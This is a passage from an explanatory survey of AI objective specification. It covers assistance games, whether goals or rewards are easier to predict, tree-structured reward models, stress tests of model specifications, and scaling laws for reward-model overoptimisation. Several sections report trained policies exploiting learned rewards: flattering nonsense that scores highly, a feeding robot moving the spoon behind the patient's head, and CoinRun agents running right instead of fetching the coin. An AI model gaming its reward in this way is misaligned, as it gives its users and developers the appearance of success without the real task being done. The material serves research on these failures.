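The assistant trained with an assistance game saved the builder 66 actions, or 27%. The comparison favours it in one respect, because it had trained with the same simulated builder that the researchers used for the test. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned baseline, but it had only nine recorded games of expert help to copy. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but its experiments don't show which works better. The researchers didn't test RLHF, partly because it is hard for a person to judge a single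 move, such as a step to the left, on its own.

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

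The experiment supports two of the benefits that Shah and colleagues claim. The assistant dug foundations while the rest of the plan was still unclear, and it learned from what people were doing anyway. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced ones. It couldn't ask questions, so the study doesn't test the third benefit. The participants also saw a fixed plan on the screen, whereas people using an assistant for real work often change their minds.

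### Computing cost and the model of the person

Exact solutions are practical only for small games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, who picks a rule telling the human what to do under each possible objective. With five human actions and ten objectives, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, such rules to consider at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the human's knowledge of the objective. More recently, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues presented what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times.

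Even with faster algorithms, a robot with the wrong model of the person can become confident about the wrong objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on the human's entire policy, not only on the action it sees. In the office-supplies example, one paperclip and one staple mean "make 50 of each" if the human is teaching. If she is acting only for herself, she would choose that combination deliberately only when θ is exactly 0.5.

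To test how much the model of the human matters, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games played by five people and created eight simulated builders. Two were trained by reinforcement learning to build as well as possible. They finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, but predicted people's actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. Builders trained only to imitate people predicted actions much better but finished only about 40% of the house. The best assistants were trained with builders that combined imitation and planning, which finished 66–75%. Eighteen games are a modest amount of data, but a new task would need its own recordings, and the effort of making them should be counted against the human effort that assistance saves.

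The standard game also assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) warns that learning from people's choices can fail when they are still finding out what they want. It studies a robot that helps someone discover their preferences by trial and error. This makes the computation harder, because the robot has to estimate what the person currently believes about their own objective.

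*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective by one of that project's researchers, concludes that assistance games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Developers adopted RLHF instead, which leaves out both the person acting alongside the agent and their uncertainty about what they want. The work on clarifying questions avoids some of the difficulty by having a language model propose a handful of possible objectives and looking only one question ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a coding assistant in an assistance game, with a language model playing the user and hidden test cases as the objective. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed, but the researchers haven't built or tested such a system.

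## Predictability of behaviour, of retraining and of training results

An assistant that infers its user's wishes can help without a complete specification, but nobody can tell in advance what it will do. Advocates of goals, written rules and readable reward models claim that these make agents more predictable. Predictability has three meanings here, and each needs its own test. To test whether people can foresee behaviour from the objective, researchers have to ask people to read the objective and predict the behaviour. To test whether retraining reproduces the behaviour, they have to train a second time from scratch. To test whether early measurements show how a training run will turn out, they have to make a forecast before the run ends.

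### Foreseeing behaviour from goals and rewards

Planning software traditionally takes a goal, which is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the storeroom". Goals seem easier to understand than rewards because there are no numbers to add up. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course.

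The three tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car. Each had six or seven facts and four or five actions. A reward was a table with a score for each combination of fact and action, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

Fifteen people read a goal or a reward table and picked which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. Each person did three tasks with each format. They were right 93.3% of the time with goals and 91.1% with rewards, a difference of one answer out of 45. With so few answers, a true difference of about ten points in either direction would also fit the data. Time taken and reported workload did not differ significantly, but 87% of participants found prediction easier with goals.

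The other 15 people watched a video and wrote an objective that would produce the behaviour in it. Two smaller follow-up studies changed the set-up.

| Study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also highlight facts that stop being true, 5 people | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Scores for facts only, one task, 15 people | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Most of the wrong goals in the main study included a temporary fact, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down before the end. Unlike a goal, a reward can be given for an intermediate step. The scoring also slightly favoured rewards, because a reward that allowed other behaviours still counted as correct, while a goal that left out a fact didn't. Excluding those rewards lowers the figure for rewards to 37.8%, still twice the figure for goals.

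In the main study, goals were much quicker to write (82 seconds against 149), and participants rated the workload lower (9.4 out of 20 against 12.7). Goals saved effort, but they did not make objectives correct more often or behaviour easier to predict. A team can write goals and still use reinforcement learning, because Rani and colleagues show that any goal of this kind can be converted into a reward for ending the task with the listed facts true.

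However, the tasks were simple. They involved no randomness, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops like the endless drinking in Hungry Thirsty. Picking the right video from three is also easier than foreseeing a loophole without a video of it.

### Reward models that people can read

A reward model learned from comparisons is usually a neural network, which people cannot read. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaces the network with a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a simulated car is within 1.16 units of its goal. Each path through the tree ends in a fixed reward for that step.

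The algorithm first uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each recorded run. The comparisons don't show which steps made a run good, so the algorithm divides the run's score equally among all its steps. The reward at the end of each path through the tree is the average score of the steps that followed that path. The algorithm adds the questions that best explain the scores, then prunes those that improve the fit too little to justify a bigger tree.

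Agents trained on about 600 simulated comparisons, which would take a person roughly an hour to make, matched those trained on the hand-written reward in two of four tasks and came close in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the method succeeded at a moon-landing task and a pendulum-balancing task but failed at a maze task and a car task, in which the car sometimes did not move towards its goal.

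The tree showed why. It correctly rewarded being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting point. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful runs in the data had simply driven forwards. Suppose a good run scores 100 over 100 steps and spends 80 of them in the corridor, while a bad run scores −100 and spends 20 there. The corridor then earns

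(80 × 1 − 20 × 1) / 100 = 0.6

per step, and everywhere else earns −0.6, even if the corridor has nothing to do with success. A designer who sees this in the tree knows to collect runs with other starting positions.

This is an advantage for debugging, but Bewley and Lecue read the tree after the agent had failed and didn't test whether anyone could have foreseen the failure from the tree alone. The four-number rewards in Hungry Thirsty were even easier to read, but they still surprised the people who wrote them.

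### Contradictions in written specifications

Plain language is the most readable form, and some developers of language models publish long documents describing how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for requests that such documents don't settle. They had language models write over 300,000 distinct requests, each forcing a choice between two values. One request was for a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered, and their answers diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests.

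The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three language models judging the answers by majority vote. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models. The judges faulted all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that would pass. For example, under the specification, models should assume good intentions and also avoid certain harms. If a request has both a legitimate research use and a dangerous one, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses.

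Other rules allowed too many different responses. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer means of protection, while others only refused, and the judges passed every answer. Someone who had read the specification couldn't have predicted which answer a given model would give.

The judges also interpreted the same text differently. Each pair agreed on only 68–77% of 5,000 answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer outlined one. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, and another failed it for leaving those topics out.

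These requests were meant to be difficult, and all five models still complied on 76% of the random sample, so everyday behaviour is presumably easier to predict. Some of the failures may also come from how OpenAI trained the models rather than from the document, and the study had no baseline. A reward model fitted to human comparisons has to resolve the same conflicts, but nobody can find them by reading it, whereas somebody can rewrite the contradictory sentences that Zhang and colleagues found.

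### Training a new agent on an old reward

A team that changes its model or algorithm has to train again, and wants the same behaviour as before. Hand-written rewards can fail to reproduce that behaviour, as the rewards overfitted to one learning algorithm did. Learned rewards have an additional weakness, because the reward model usually trains alongside the agent and so learns mainly about situations that agent reached.

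McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze reward models after training and used each one to train new agents from scratch. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, they varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they trained ten reward models, and five new agents on each. When the original agents practised for longer, they performed better, but the new agents trained on the resulting reward models performed worse.

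The researchers hypothesise that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about clumsy movement and gives poor guidance to a new agent, which starts out clumsy. They didn't find the same effect in a small grid world.

The grid world had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom went outside, so the reward model's predictions for the outer room were close to arbitrary. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, some earning nearly nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed the same with one reward model or five, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the difference.

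Averaging the predictions of several reward models makes traps less likely. For a rough calculation, suppose the outer room has 50 squares whose prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a square becomes a trap if its error exceeds 2. With one reward model, the chance of at least one trap is 68%. Averaging five independent models cuts the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to about 0.02%. Real reward models trained on the same comparisons share some of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller. Planning for the worst case, as in inverse reward design, would also avoid such squares, but it would make the agent too cautious.

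All the comparisons in these experiments were simulated and the true rewards were simple, but the result agrees with the Atari experiments described earlier, in which new agents exploited frozen reward models. Although this problem doesn't affect a team that keeps the first agent and discards the reward model, a team that plans to reuse the model should train a new agent on it at least once before relying on it.

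### Accurate rewards that train poor policies

Checking how well a reward model predicts preferences it hasn't seen takes much less compute than retraining. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that this check can be badly misleading. They fitted reward models to about 52,000 simulated comparisons in three tasks, then used those models to train policies, with three seeds each.

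| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself had worked, because the bad policies earned more of the learned reward than the good ones did. The reward models had picked up on things that merely accompanied success, an error known as causal confusion. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. A rule that rewards moving the spoon backwards ranks those runs correctly:

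| Position of the spoon | Reward for closeness to the mouth | Reward for moving backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | 20 |

The two rules differ only in the last row, which the data hardly covered, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed helped a lot, but a designer has to know which inputs are irrelevant. Tien and colleagues had collected all their comparisons before training. They recommend using broader data and asking people further questions during training, which would give them a chance to mark down the spinning arm.

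Fluri and colleagues proved the general point in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: a reward model can have a low average error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy falls far short of the best one. An invented example shows how. Suppose the best ordinary response to a prompt is worth 1, and the reward model scores all ordinary responses perfectly. One response in a thousand in the data is flattering nonsense, worth 0, which the model scores at 2. The average error is

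0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

which looks excellent. But a policy that maximises the predicted reward writes nothing except flattering nonsense, and its regret is 1, the largest possible. An average error below 0.001 would rule this out, because the nonsense would then have to score less than 1. If the nonsense made up one response in a million, the error would have to be below 0.000001. A low enough error does guarantee low regret, but how low depends on the rarest behaviour that the policy might discover.

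A reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how fast training will go either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model can improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one if the more accurate one gives nearly equal rewards to the policy's initial responses. In experiments for *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models that were more accurate on the public benchmark RewardBench2 tended to improve the policy less. A developer choosing between reward models would therefore do better to train a policy briefly with each and score the resulting policies than to pick the reward model at the top of a leaderboard.

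### Forecasting when a reward model stops helping

A developer would like to know when a policy will start to exploit its reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first quantitative answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge to supply the "true" score. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a policy against the smaller models.

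They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the alternative was ordinary reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of D_KL, the distance from the starting model, the true score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first and β how quickly exploitation eats into the gain. For best-of-n the score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Choosing from 60,000 would lower the true score to 1.16, while the predicted reward would keep rising.

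Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then checked it up to n = 60,000, so they were testing a forecast. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the peak true score for other sizes. In their experiments, a penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early and gave no better true score at the same distance from that model, though they warn that this could depend on the settings.

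The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true score, and the formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the peak.

None of this showed how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as picking the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can involve no more than 2M responses. In their model, the gain in true score is therefore at most

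σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted D_KL and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, 10,000 comparisons support a K of about 9.9 and 100,000 support about 12.2. Ten times the data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 11%. Letting the policy move further than the data supports gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm curve with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97–99% of the variation. They again used a large reward model as the judge. A developer whose judges are people has no true score to plot, so must pay for enough human judgements of partly trained policies to estimate the coefficients.

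### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

With verifiable rewards the score is cheap to measure, so forecasting is easier. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the share of mathematics problems a model solves after C GPU hours of training with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of GPU hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, two hypothetical methods might both start at 20% with B = 1. The fast starter has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU hours, and the slow starter has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 4,000.

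| GPU hours | Fast starter | Slow starter |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| 16,000 | 48.2% | 52.0% |
| 64,000 | 49.5% | 57.6% |

A team would choose the wrong method if it compared final scores after 4,000 hours, but could choose the right one by fitting the curves. Khatri and colleagues found that rankings did reverse like this in practice. For example, small batches often looked better early on, but larger ones overtook them.

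In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the score up to 100,000 hours. From three repeats of a smaller run, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 2 percentage points. The forecasts worked for stable training recipes, but some of the alternative recipes became unstable after a few thousand hours. The researchers varied the algorithm but always rewarded correct answers, so the study can't show whether verifiable rewards make training easier to forecast than learned or hand-written ones.

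Forecasts are riskier the further ahead they extend. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolating up to twice the computing time was highly reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning. It also notes that the plateau usually appears too late for most projects to reach. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), most runs within the fixed budgets covered only the early part of the curve.

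Early data can't determine the ceiling. With B = 1, a curve with a total gain of 40 points and a midpoint of 4,000 hours gives a gain of just under 4 points after 400 hours, and so does a curve with a total gain of 80 points and a midpoint of 8,000 hours. After 16,000 hours, the first gives a gain of 32 points and the second 53. Forecasts from smaller models can also be unreliable, as the poor transfer of DPO settings between model sizes showed. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that a model's loss at the end of pretraining strongly predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

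### Smooth curves and surprising agents

Developers can forecast an agent's score without knowing how the agent will earn it. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as a case where agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. The reward is correct and easy to read. Even if the training curve were smooth, identical across seeds and perfectly forecast, it would look the same for both kinds of agent, because their behaviour differs only when the coin is moved.

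In their work on scaling curves, Khatri and colleagues forecast scores on held-out problems similar to those in the training set. In runs with small batches, those scores kept rising while results on separate benchmarks stalled. A developer relying on the forecast curve would have kept paying for training that no longer improved the benchmark results.

Performance can also worsen in a regular way. In *Fidelity Regret* (2026), language models proposed designs and then revised them using an automatic score. Under a stricter reference, average regret rose from 0.60 after one round of revision to 0.74 after five, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. In a controlled test, the researchers scored one set of proposals against two references. More optimisation would have looked like progress on the automatic score alone in both cases, but regret rose against the reference that conflicted with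 that score and fell against the one that agreed with it.

An agent's behaviour after training can also be easy to predict when the course of training is not. On the 60-state chain with a single reward at the right-hand end, a trained agent will clearly move right. But the time an agent takes to first find the reward varies enormously from run to run, and its score stays at zero until then, so there is no trend to extrapolate.
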